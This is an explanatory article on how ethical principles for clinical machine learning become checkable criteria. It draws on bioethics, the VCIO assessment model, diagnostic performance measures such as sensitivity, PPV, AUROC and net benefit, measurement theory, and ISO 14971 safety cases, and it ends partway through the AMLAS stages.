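# Turning ethical principles into checkable criteria for machine learning in healthcare

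## Ethical principles for medical AI and what makes a criterion checkable

Clinical AI is machine learning software that doctors, nurses and patients use during care. One example is an alarm for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and is among the leading causes of death in hospitals. The alarm scans the vital signs and laboratory results of every patient on a ward and alerts staff when the pattern suggests that sepsis is starting. The hope is that an earlier warning will give clinicians more time to prescribe antibiotics (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023, *MLHOps*). Other programs mark signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays or calculate risk scores. ADNEX, for example, estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use that estimate to choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one.

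Governments, companies and professional bodies have written dozens of ethical guidelines for medical AI. Most consist of principles, which are broad moral demands, such as "do no harm", that don't specify what an inspector should look at. A hospital deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alarm needs something narrower. Assessment designers therefore break each principle into criteria, which are conditions that count towards fulfilling it, and break the criteria into items. An item is a single question or test that an assessor, the person or body who judges the tool, can answer from evidence. This nested arrangement is called a hierarchy. In one version, the VCIO model, the levels are values, criteria, indicators and observables.

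### The principles

The usual starting point is four principles from medical ethics, which the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published in 1979 in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Respect for autonomy means letting people make informed decisions about their own care. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm, and beneficence is the duty to do good and to weigh benefits against risks. Justice means treating people fairly and distributing care fairly.

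Beauchamp and Childress deliberately separated not harming from doing good. The Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the same period, had treated the first as part of the second. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts Beauchamp and Childress's objection that duties not to injure people are stricter than duties to benefit them. The distinction matters for software that helps some patients and harms others. If an alarm speeds up treatment for a hundred patients and delays it for three, the benefit to the hundred does not by itself justify the delay for the three.

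None of the four principles can decide a case by itself. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* calls them "empty of content" until someone supplies the facts. Beauchamp calls the process of narrowing a principle "specification", which *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) quotes as "reducing the indeterminateness of abstract recommendations". For instance, "respect autonomy" becomes an instruction to follow patients' advance directives when they are no longer competent, if they wrote them while they were. When two principles conflict, Beauchamp and Childress add balancing, which means judging case by case which one should prevail.

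Braus reports that the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert object that no theory ties the four principles together, so anyone who wants a definite instruction has to import values from elsewhere. *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (Childress and Beauchamp, 2021) defends the principles as part of a morality that people share, against opponents who deny that such a morality exists. A checklist designer can leave that dispute open, but the objection about imported values applies to checklists too, because whoever turns "do no harm" into a checklist item makes moral choices that the principle does not specify.

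*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and found that the four principles of bioethics covered most of their content. The four do not address the fact that hardly anyone outside a small group of developers can see how AI systems work, so the paper proposes a fifth principle, explicability. This combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). Explicability supports the other four because nobody can judge whether a system does good or harm without some understanding of what it does.

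The World Health Organization (WHO) published a list specifically for health in 2021. ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), a version from the International Telecommunication Union, gives the six principles as follows:

- Protect human autonomy. Humans stay in control of medical decisions, and patients keep their privacy and their right to informed consent.
- Promote human well-being, safety and the public interest. The technology should not harm people, and developers and users keep measuring how it performs.
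- Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility. Developers publish enough about the design for outsiders to scrutinise it, and explanations suit the people who receive them.
- Foster responsibility and accountability. Identifiable people answer for proper use, and those whom a decision harms can obtain redress.
- Ensure inclusiveness and equity. Access does not depend on age, gender, income or ability, and the technology is free of bias.
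- Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. Institutions keep checking whether a tool works where they use it, withdraw it if it does not, and limit its environmental cost.

Alongside these lists, people who assess medical software speak of three broad goals. A tool is valid when its output is accurate and clinically meaningful for the intended patients and use. It is safe when the risk of harm from using it stays acceptably low, including harm from staff trusting it too much or learning to ignore it. It is trustworthy when people have good reason to rely on it and on the organisations behind it. Trustworthiness is the broadest goal and includes safety and validity, along with matters such as fairness, privacy and accountability. ALTAI, a European checklist, divides it into seven requirements.

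The goals overlap heavily. ITU gives the example of a skin cancer program trained on only one skin colour. Its output may be wrong for patients with another skin colour, which would make it invalid for them, unsafe if their doctors act on it, and unfair. Accuracy does not guarantee safety, and ITU warns about accurate diagnoses of conditions for which the patient has no access to treatment.

### How far principles get on their own

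*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) counted more than 70 documents of recommendations on AI ethics from the preceding three years. It described a field that had roughly agreed on principles but neglected how to apply them.

Later evidence from hospitals supports this. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 673 papers on hospital AI, published up to the end of 2023, addressed the six WHO principles. The papers discussed an average of two principles in depth, both before and after the WHO guidance came out. Only 44 papers developed a clinical application. Of those, 21 dealt in depth with transparency and explainability, but only five did so with well-being and safety. The reviewers concluded that developers acknowledged principles but rarely put them into practice. None of the 44 tools had reached routine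 use, so the review provides little evidence about products on the market.

Splitting a principle into smaller parts does not necessarily make it easier to check. Katirai (2023), in *The ethics of advancing artificial intelligence in healthcare*, divided the six WHO principles into 30 sub-codes and used them to analyse the Japanese government's research plan for an "AI hospital". One sub-code, "Should not harm people", is as hard to check as the principle it came from. The coding still showed that no sentence in the plan fitted that sub-code. Of the 44 sentences that fitted the principle of well-being and safety, 43 fitted only its general heading, and most of these promised benefits such as a lighter workload. Katirai did the coding alone, so we don't know whether a second reader would have sorted the sentences the same way.

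### The parts of a checkable item

As a working test, a criterion is checkable if two independent assessors, given the same evidence, would reach the same answer. Its wording must therefore specify what to examine, which evidence counts, what threshold separates yes from no, who judges, and when. If it leaves any of these open, assessors will each decide it for themselves.

Take the sentence "the sepsis alarm should not harm patients". Two assessors could read it, inspect the same alarm and disagree completely, one because a patient died after the alarm stayed silent, the other because the software never touches anybody. The first step is to say how harm would come about. An alarm can miss a patient who is developing sepsis. It can also sound so often for no reason that staff stop reacting, which Khattak and colleagues call alarm fatigue and link to possibly worse outcomes. So:

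> The alarm should sound for patients who are developing sepsis, and should not sound so often for other patients that staff stop responding.

This is already a choice. Needless antibiotics are a harm too, and so is the false comfort of a silent alarm, and neither is in the new sentence. The second step names the evidence:

> In this hospital's records, a large share of adult inpatients who met the Sepsis-3 definition set off the alarm before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, and a reasonable share of all patients who set off the alarm met that definition.

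Sepsis-3 is the international consensus definition of 2016. Without a fixed definition, one assessor might count sepsis from billing codes and another from laboratory values. The condition about antibiotics rules out alarms that merely repeat what the doctor has already noticed. The two strangers would now pull the same records and calculate the same two percentages, and they could still quarrel over whether 70% is "a large share". The third step adds the threshold, the judge and the date:

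> Over the past six months, did the alarm sound before the first antibiotic order for at least 80% of adult ward patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition? Over the same period, did at least 25% of the patients who set off the alarm meet that definition? A hospital statistician who had no part in building or buying the alarm answers both questions from the records, first after a trial period in which the alarm runs without alerting staff, and then every six months.

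The 80% and 25% thresholds are invented for this illustration. Suppose 6,000 adults pass through the wards in six months and 300 of them develop sepsis. An alarm that just meets both thresholds stays silent, or sounds too late, for 60 of the 300, and it sends staff to 720 patients who do not have sepsis. Whether that amounts to "not harming patients" is a moral question, which the hospital answered when it picked the numbers. The strangers agree because they no longer have to consider that question. The item does not measure whether more patients survived.

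### Items about tools, documents and organisations

Floridi and colleagues noted that the principles they compared did not make clear whether developers or the technology should refrain from doing harm. A checkable criterion has to specify which it applies to, and in practice this varies between criteria.

Some items concern how well the tool performs. ITU wants tests broad enough to reveal differences in performance by race, ethnicity, gender and age. A matching item would be whether the alarm's hit rate among women is within five percentage points of its hit rate among men. Checking this requires running the software on patient data or analysing results from its use. This is expensive, and the answer holds only for patients like the ones in the data.

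Assessors can check other items by reading a document. ITU lists, under transparency, accurate information about a technology's assumptions, its limitations and the properties of its data. An assessor can check whether the technical file gives the ages of the patients whose records were used to train the model. This takes minutes, and two assessors will seldom disagree about the answer, but a file can accurately describe a bad tool.

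Process items concern what an organisation's staff do around the tool, for example whether a named doctor reviewed the alarm's missed cases in the last quarter and what the hospital changed as a result. Much of what the WHO principles require is of this type, including continuous monitoring, redress for injured patients and the withdrawal of tools that do not work. The weakness of these items is the evidence, because an assessor who reads only the hospital's monitoring policy, and never the minutes or the log of changes, is treating a process item as a document item.

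### Measures of performance

Items that test a tool mostly rely on a few statistical measures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these measures by testing ADNEX on 894 women whose data were not used to build it. Surgery showed that 434 of the women's tumours were malignant and 460 were benign.

ADNEX produces a probability, so a yes-or-no answer requires a decision threshold. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the model classified 578 women as high risk. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour (true positives, TP) and 164 a benign one (false positives, FP). Of the 316 women it classified as low risk, 296 had a benign tumour (true negatives, TN) and 20 a malignant one (false negatives, FN).

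| Measure | Meaning | Formula | ADNEX at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 414 / 434 = 0.95 |
| Specificity | share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag | TN / (TN + FP) | 296 / 460 = 0.64 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of flagged patients who have the disease | TP / (TP + FP) | 414 / 578 = 0.72 |

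In the sepsis item, the 80% is a minimum sensitivity and the 25% a minimum PPV. Sensitivity and specificity start from the true diagnosis, which nobody has at the bedside. PPV starts from the tool's output, which is what the doctor has in hand, and Van Calster and colleagues regard it as more relevant clinically for that reason. It also depends on how common the disease is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

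In the ADNEX data, 49% of tumours were malignant. In a clinic where 5% are malignant, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 12%. The same tool can pass a PPV item in one hospital and fail it in another, which is a reason for the item to specify the patient population. The number of patients also matters. With 20 cases of sepsis, one patient changes the sensitivity by five percentage points. Van Calster and colleagues mention early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 patients with the event.

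The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often just AUC) needs no threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals a simple probability:

AUROC = P(predicted risk of a random patient with the disease > predicted risk of a random patient without it)

Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX scored 0.91, which means that in about nine of every ten pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour, the malignant one had the higher predicted risk. AUROC depends only on the ranking, not on the size of the probabilities. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91 but put even women at extreme risk below the 10% threshold.

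Calibration covers what AUROC leaves out. A model is well calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of x, the proportion who have the disease is also x:

P(disease | predicted risk = x) = x, for every x

Researchers usually check whether predicted risks match outcomes by plotting observed proportions against those risks. A cruder summary is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of actual cases divided by the sum of the predicted risks. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, with 434 malignant tumours observed and roughly 353 expected. The model ranked these women well by risk but underestimated their risk on average.

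The choice of threshold is where the ethics comes back in. Operating extensively at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour that gets the right one. When clinicians from several countries discussed ADNEX, their acceptable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. Net benefit builds this exchange rate into the score, with N the number of patients and t the threshold:

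Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

For ADNEX at 10% this comes to 0.44, against 0.43 for giving every woman the extensive operation, a much smaller margin than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC value shows a model is useful, and that good discrimination and calibration do not show that anyone should use it. They also reject fixed minimums for sensitivity, such as "we must find 90% of the cancers", because the number of false positives that results varies with specificity and prevalence. The same objection applies to the invented 80% in the sepsis item. A hospital that adopts such a figure still has to decide how many needless work-ups it would accept to catch one more case of sepsis.

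## The steps from a principle to something observable

Turning "the sepsis alarm should not harm patients" into an item took three steps, each involving a choice. The VCIO model, from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), gives such steps fixed levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the computer scientists, philosophers, engineers and social scientists who wrote the report.

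Two years later VDE published a standard based on the model, VDE SPEC 90012, titled *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote it with a group of outside experts. It covers AI products in general, so a hospital has to adapt it. Products receive grades but there is no pass mark, so buyers or regulators decide which grades they will accept.

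### The four levels

A value, called a "principle" so far, is a general concern that should guide action, such as transparency or justice. A criterion defines what counts as fulfilling or violating the value. People usually cannot observe directly whether a criterion is met, so they look for a sign of it, called an indicator. In practice, every indicator is a question. The observables are the possible states of the sign, given as answers graded from A (best) to G (worst), like the energy label on a refrigerator. An indicator and its graded answers together form an item, the term used in the previous section.

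The 2022 standard has five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Transparency has four criteria, namely documentation of data sets (T1), documentation of how the system operates (T2), intelligibility (T3), and access for people outside the relevant authorities (T4). The first item under T1 is T1.1, "Is the data's origin documented?" An assessor picks one of these answers:

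| Grade | Answer to T1.1 |
|---|---|
| A | Yes, in structured datasheets with detailed information on data handling, the data collector and the collection method |
| B | Yes, in structured datasheets on the same three matters, but with some of the information missing |
| C | Yes, there is information on the three matters, but it is thin or incomplete and not in structured datasheets |
| D | Only general information on the data's origin |
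| E, F | (no description) |
| G | No |

A datasheet here is a form with fixed headings that describes a data set.

### Grading a set of chest X-rays

In an invented example, a company trains a program to mark signs of pneumonia, using 40,000 chest X-rays. A university hospital supplied 25,000, a district hospital 10,000 and a commercial data broker 5,000. For the hospitals' images, the company's datasheet lists the department that exported them, the dates, the X-ray machines and each processing step, such as deleting patients' names and discarding blurred images. For the broker's images, the entry under "collector" reads "various clinics".

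This data set gets a B. The datasheet has the right structure, but nobody can tell who collected one in eight of the images. If the company had kept the same facts in emails and a spreadsheet, the grade would be C, even though it would know just as much about its data. A note saying only that the images "come from European hospitals" would get a D.

Two assessors could still disagree about whether T1.1 is met. One might accept "portable and fixed machines" as detailed information on the collection method, while the other wants the model of each machine and the exposure settings. T1.1 specifies what to examine and which evidence counts, but "detailed" is a much less precise threshold than the 80% in the sepsis item. T1.1 also does not specify who judges or when.

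A good grade on T1.1 is weak evidence that the images are suitable for training. Suppose the datasheet accurately records that every portable X-ray came from intensive care, where staff use portable machines because the patients are too ill to move. Many of those patients have pneumonia, so the program could learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease, and the grade would stay the same.

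The next item, T1.2, comes closer to the problem. It covers whether developers analysed and documented the data's characteristics, including its fit to the place of use, its potential for bias, and possible proxies. A proxy is a feature that stands in for something else, as the portable machine does for severe illness. But T1.2 is also about documentation, so a company can find the intensive-care problem, describe it in full, train on the images anyway and still get an A. The standard links T1.2 to an item on bias under fairness and another under reliability, where an assessor would have to check how the company responded to the problem.

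A separate item, T4.3, grades access to the documentation. The grade is A if everyone can read it, D if only the competent authorities can, and G if nobody outside the development team can. A company can therefore get an A on T1.1 and a G on T4.3 for a datasheet that no outsider can read.

### Why the lower levels do not follow from the higher ones

The AI Ethics Impact Group insists that nobody can deduce criteria from values, or indicators from criteria. On this view, someone can accept transparency as a value and still reject T1.1 or its grades. The group holds that people have to argue for each level separately, because the "normative load runs through all four levels".

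The group uses the example of a lake, which comes from one of its members, the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Everyone around the lake values good water quality. People who drink from it take that to mean clean drinking water, while fishers take it to mean water that feeds the fish. Phosphate is an indicator for both criteria, but a low level suits the drinkers better than the fish. A chemist can measure the phosphate precisely and still not know whether the level is good, because that depends on whether the lake is meant for drinking or fishing.

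Access to the X-rays raises the same difficulty, because letting more outsiders examine the images makes the program more transparent but increases the risk to patients' privacy. The number of people with access is easy to count, but whether a high number should earn an A or a G depends on whether the assessor is rating transparency or privacy.

The differences between the two versions of the model support the group's claim. The question in T1.1 has the same wording in the 2020 report, but the answers are different. In 2020, the top answer required a comprehensive log of all training and operating data, plus version control (a record of every change to the data set). A company with a complete datasheet and no such log would have missed the top answer in 2020 but gets an A in 2022. Logging and version control now appear under accountability, and environmental sustainability, one of six values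 in 2020, has become a criterion under fairness. The criterion above T1.1 has changed from "Disclosure of origin of data sets" to "Documentation of data sets", which is a considerably weaker demand. Several people worked on both documents, so these differences can't be attributed to two camps with different ideals; the word "transparency" is broad enough to cover both versions.

If every level needs a new value judgement, it matters who makes it. The project group for the 2022 standard included staff of BASF, Siemens, Bosch and SAP, researchers from several universities, and an expert from the certification company TÜV Süd. It had no member from a hospital or a patient organisation, and VDE's procedure does not require all interested parties to take part. That is reasonable for a standard for industrial products, but a hospital that adopts the grades unchanged also adopts this group's judgement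 of what patients and doctors need to know.

### An extra level for principles

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, revised the model in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025). Hillerbrand had also worked on the 2020 report. Their version, VPCIO, adds principles between values and criteria. They define a value as a desirable state and a principle as a norm that guides action. They name only three values: well-being, justice and understanding. They treat transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability, which are all values in the VDE standard, as principles.

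The main reason to put principles between desirable states and criteria is that a developer who hears only that understanding is desirable doesn't yet know what to do, whereas "be transparent" is at least an instruction. Including principles also makes the model easier to connect to AI ethics guidelines, which consist mostly of principles. Many of the same principles recur across guidelines, so the designer of a hierarchy can start with ones that many people already accept.

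Another advantage of the revision for medicine is that the principles of bioethics fit into it unchanged. Beneficence and the prevention of harm are directly under well-being, with more specific principles such as reliability below them.

In the X-ray example, the extra level changes the reasons for the item but not the company's grade. Martin and colleagues adopt the criterion on data sets unchanged, so T1.1 and its grades stay the same and the company still gets a B. In VPCIO, however, transparency serves both understanding and justice. A datasheet full of technical terms may help an engineer understand the program but be useless to a patient who wants to contest a diagnosis. Someone who knows that the item serves both values is more likely to notice this. Martin and colleagues suggest writing separate items for groups with different needs.

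They developed the model around a robot that searches for radioactive hazards, then tried it on an app that swaps faces in photographs. Assessing the robot required criteria that the VDE standard lacks, such as one on uncertainty in what the robot detects. They conclude that designers have to adapt the items to each system and use. The test scenarios are fictional, so they illustrate how the model works but provide no evidence that assessors judge better with five levels than with four.

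### Specification: narrowing a norm

VCIO and VPCIO provide levels but offer little help in judging whether a step from one level down to the next is a good one. Two older bodies of theory help with this. One is specification, Beauchamp's name for narrowing a principle. The philosopher Henry Richardson gave it a more exact form in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990).

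In Richardson's version, the new norm keeps the old demand but adds clauses about who must act, when, how and towards whom, so it covers fewer actions:

acts covered by the specified norm ⊂ acts covered by the original norm

In a common example, parents who are Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a treatment that their child needs. The norm "respect parents' decisions" then conflicts with the norm "protect children". The first norm can be specified so that doctors should respect a parental refusal unless it amounts to abuse or neglect or violates a right of the child. If the refusal is neglect, only the norm "protect children" still applies and the conflict is gone, but someone has to judge whether the refusal is neglect.

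*Brevi riflessioni sullo specificazionismo morale, e i suoi limiti* (2025) explains that in Richardson's model, a change to a norm counts as a specification only if the new norm meets conditions on how it relates to the original, so that people can see it still respects the original. The same article finds the method useful for clearing up apparent tensions but weaker in hard cases. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) takes up the objection about imported values and traces those values to a view of what is good and bad for human beings. The ethicist Timothy Furlan discusses a more radical challenge, that morality is uncodifiable. If no set of rules can capture in advance what is right in every case, nobody can ever finish specifying a principle.

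Even so, the four questions are a handy test for an item. "Be transparent about the training data" might become:

> Before a hospital buys the program, the developer gives its radiologists a datasheet that states where every image came from.

This version specifies who acts, when, how and towards whom. T1.1 covers only the "how", and T4.3 covers the "towards whom". Neither item specifies who must hand over the datasheet or when.

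### Systematised concepts and construct validity

The other body of theory comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure abstractions that no instrument can measure directly, such as intelligence or democracy. They call these abstractions constructs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these social science methods to computer systems. It distinguishes reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, from construct validity, which is whether the measurement captures the construct. (Reliability here is a property of a measurement, not the VDE value of the same name.) Construct validity is a matter of degree, and researchers have to support it with several kinds of evidence.

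Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the path from a construct to a number into four levels, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which states what can be observed and how the observations are combined. The third level is the measurement instruments, such as instructions for human raters or a scoring rule, and the fourth is the measurements themselves. Wallach and colleagues wrote for evaluators of generative AI, but they note that the framework also works for other machine learning systems.

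Their running example is text that demeans social groups. This phrase is broad, so the researchers first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then list linguistic patterns that demean these groups, such as comparing their members to animals, and define the amount of demeaning text as the total number of such patterns. To apply this definition, they need measurement instruments, so they write instructions, train people to find the patterns, and add up the counts.

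Either step can go wrong. People with disabilities might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", a pattern they know well. That is a fault in the definition, and more careful counting would not fix it. An audit might instead find a programming error that leaves one pattern out of the total, which is a fault in the instrument. Wallach and colleagues call disputes about the definition conceptual and disputes about the instruments operational. They want to keep the two apart because patients, users or regulators can join a debate about a definition, while hardly anyone outside the technical team can follow a debate about code. They complain that machine learning researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to the instruments, so nobody can tell exactly what the resulting score measures.

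The branch that ends in T1.1 fits this scheme roughly as follows:

| VCIO level | Entry for the X-rays | Level in measurement theory |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Transparency | Background concept |
| Criterion | Documentation of data sets | Part of the systematised concept |
| Indicator | "Is the data's origin documented?" | Part of the systematised concept |
| Observables | The answers A to G | Instrument |
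| Recorded observable | B | Measurement |

The indicator fits only loosely, because its wording is also part of the instrument. Wallach and colleagues themselves use "indicator" for a variable that captures some observable property, such as the number of times a pattern occurs.

The working test from the previous section was that two independent assessors should reach the same answer. In measurement theory, that test checks only whether a grade is reliable. If a hundred assessors all give the X-rays a B, the grade is highly reliable but may still be a poor measure of transparency.

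### One error seen from both theories

A health example in Jacobs and Wallach shows how closely the two theories agree. Some American health care organisations give extra support to patients with complex conditions, and use predictive models to choose the patients who would benefit most. The designers assumed that these are the patients with the greatest care needs. Many of the models use cost as a proxy for need, and predict each patient's future costs from past ones.

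In a study that Jacobs and Wallach recount, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a model that selected patients by their predicted healthcare costs. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, a smaller share than expected given the poorer average health of Black Americans. Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs, because they had had less access to care and less had been spent on treating the same illness.

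When the principle was specified, "give extra care to patients with the greatest needs" became "give extra care to patients with the highest predicted costs". The second norm replaces the first rather than narrowing it, because it includes some patients whose care is expensive but who are less ill, and leaves out others who are very ill but have had little treatment. Adding details about who, when or how to the first norm would not turn need into cost. In measurement theory, cost is a bad operationalisation of need because it reflects access to care as well as health. Jacobs and Wallach call this a failure of substantive validity, which requires a measure to include what belongs to the construct and nothing else.

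Both theories place the error in the step from need to cost. The norm behind that step is defensible, and a model can predict costs very accurately and still select the wrong patients. Only measurement theory provides a way to find the error in data, which is to compare the health of patients with equal scores. An earlier assumption, that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, is also questionable. A dying patient may need a great deal of care but gain little from a support programme, and comparing scores cannot settle who should have priority in that case.

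The same analysis applies to T1.1, where "disclosure" became "documentation" between 2020 and 2022. A developer can now satisfy the criterion without showing the datasheet to anyone, so meeting it no longer guarantees disclosure. The definition now leaves out the people to whom the tool is supposed to be transparent, and more detailed grades for T1.1 would not fix that. T4.3 does include them, but this helps only someone who reads the two grades together.

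### Hierarchies built from the bottom up

All the hierarchies so far start with a value and break it down. One can also start with the specific demands in existing guidelines and sort them into groups. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) does this for model cards, the short documents that developers publish alongside an AI model to describe it. The paper codes 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies and ten model cards, and derives 43 requirements in twelve groups, under four headings: reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence.

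Sorting the requirements still involves value judgements, although taking each one from an existing document seems to avoid the problem of deduction. The first round of coding produced ten themes, the second five and the third four. Puhlfürß and colleagues acknowledge that they had to interpret the guidelines to form the main headings, because their structures overlapped or contradicted each other. They also placed the quality of training data under reliability, while the VDE standard puts its items on data documentation under transparency.

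The choice of sources matters as much as the sorting. By the paper's count, 17 of the 26 guidelines called for an explanation of how developers protect the privacy of the people in the data, but none of the ten model cards contained one. All ten cards described the quality of the data, the training process or the results, but only 11 guidelines called for this. A hierarchy built from the cards alone would have had no privacy requirement. Bottom-up coding is a good way to find out what people already ask for, but it cannot produce an item that nobody has thought of yet.

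### Trees and graphs

In the medical cases, one item can relate to several values, although most published hierarchies look like trees, in which each item belongs to one criterion and each criterion to one value. A record of which machine took each X-ray supports transparency because it shows where the data came from. It also supports reliability because it helps establish whether the program will work with another hospital's machines. If hospitals in poorer areas have older machines, the record matters for fairness too. The AI Ethics Impact Group allows for this by letting one indicator serve several criteria.

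In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) drew on VCIO to break five principles into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables for a military drone that searches an area for targets such as a mobile radar. They connected all of these in a graph with no loops, where each entry can have several entries above it as well as below it, so one attribute can count towards several principles. They tested the drone in simulation, where a computer can record every observable on every run, but few hospitals have anything comparable.

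*MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a medically oriented proposal, links its entries along the stages of a tool's development. It starts from the demand for transparency and identifies what could go wrong, such as a program's explanation of its output not matching how it actually reached that output. It then attaches checks for this risk to the stages where developers make the relevant decisions.

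Graphs describe the work more accurately than trees, and they save assessors from answering the same question three times under three headings. But they are harder to read, because one bad answer can affect several principles instead of a single branch. For example, a missing record of X-ray machines can lower the grades for transparency, reliability and fairness, and a hospital may not realise that all three poor grades come from one gap in a datasheet.

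## Breaking down safety: from hazards to a structured argument

The VCIO model starts from something desirable, such as transparency, and defines what counts as having it. Safety engineers start from what could go wrong. They list the ways a tool could injure someone, then derive conditions that make each injury less likely or less serious. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) explains that the law already requires medical device manufacturers to manage risks and to verify and validate their products, whether or not machine learning is involved. The usual guide to risk management for medical devices is the international standard ISO 14971.

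### From a hazard to a test

In ISO 14971, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. Severity measures how bad the consequences could be. Risk combines severity with the probability that harm occurs.

With the sepsis alarm, one hazard is silence while a patient is developing sepsis. The situation becomes hazardous when a nurse relies on the alarm and does not look in on that patient. The harm is organ failure or death that earlier antibiotics might have prevented. Its likelihood has two factors:

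P(harm) = P(hazardous situation) × P(harm | hazardous situation)

In the earlier invented example, the alarm missed 60 of the 300 sepsis cases among 6,000 patients. Suppose nurses notice 45 of the 60 in time anyway, and the delay seriously harms one in five of the other 15. The probability of serious harm is then 15/6,000 × 1/5, or one in 2,000. If nurses noticed 52 or 53 of the 60, the risk would fall by about half without any change to the software, which is why safety engineers insist on analysing the ward as well as the software. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer has to set and defend its own.

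The next step is to write a safety requirement, a condition that keeps the hazard under control, and then a test for it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a program that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise the blood pressure of patients with severe sepsis. A sudden large increase in dose can disturb the heart's rhythm, and a sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse. The researchers therefore treated any change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute between consecutive doses as hazardous, and counted how often the program recommended one. It did so in 756 of 2,160 cases (35%), while the clinicians who treated the same patients made such a change in 60 (3%).

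The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty for large dose changes and the relative change in dose as an extra input. The rate fell to 8%, a big improvement but still more than twice the clinicians' rate. The test can't determine whether 8% is safe enough.

### The assurance case

A real tool has many hazards and test results, and somebody has to judge from them whether it is safe enough for a given use. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that judgment as a structured argument from a top claim, through sub-claims, to evidence. When the top claim is about safety, engineers usually call the assurance case a safety case.

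Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Regulators in these industries had switched from prescribing how to build things to setting goals and leaving companies to show how they had met them. They expected detailed rules to lag behind the technology.

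Many engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Researchers at the University of York developed it in the 1990s from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument. The main elements are below, with invented examples for the sepsis alarm.

| Element | Function | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The claim to be supported | The alarm is acceptably safe on this hospital's adult wards |
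| Context | The conditions under which the claim is meant to hold | Nurses take vital signs every four hours |
| Strategy | How the sub-claims support the claim | Argue over each identified hazard in turn |
| Sub-goal | A narrower claim | The alarm sounds in time for patients who are developing sepsis |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The statistician's report on six months of records |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as given | A nurse responds to each alarm within 30 minutes |
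| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why a sensitivity of 80% is enough here |

The evidence never proves the top claim. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) quotes the view that an assurance case offers "defeasible reasons", meaning reasons that new information can undermine. If the hospital starts taking vital signs every eight hours, the statistician's report is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim.

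### AMLAS: a safety case for the machine learning component

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at York also set out a six-stage method for the part of the safety case that concerns a machine learning model. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN template into which developers insert their own claims and evidence. Developers often have to go back a stage, for instance when a failed test reveals a gap in the data. The medical examples are scattered through the guidance and mostly concern cancer screening from X-rays.

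1. Scoping. Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the model has to meet. Less depends on the model if a clinician checks every image independently.
2. Safety requirements. Developers translate those requirements into things they can measure in a model. They need at least one requirement for performance, such as minimum rates of correct diagnosis, and one for robustness, such as classifying an X-ray correctly even if it is rotated by up to 15 degrees.
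3. Data management. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a British screening program, relevance might mean images from the types of X-ray machine that British hospitals use. Developers divide the data into one set for building the model, one for their own tests and one for verification.
4. Model learning. Developers train several candidate models, test them, and record why they chose one. They have to weigh different errors differently. In a program that refers patients with eye disease, for example, it is worse to mark an urgent case for observation than to do the same with a semi-urgent one.
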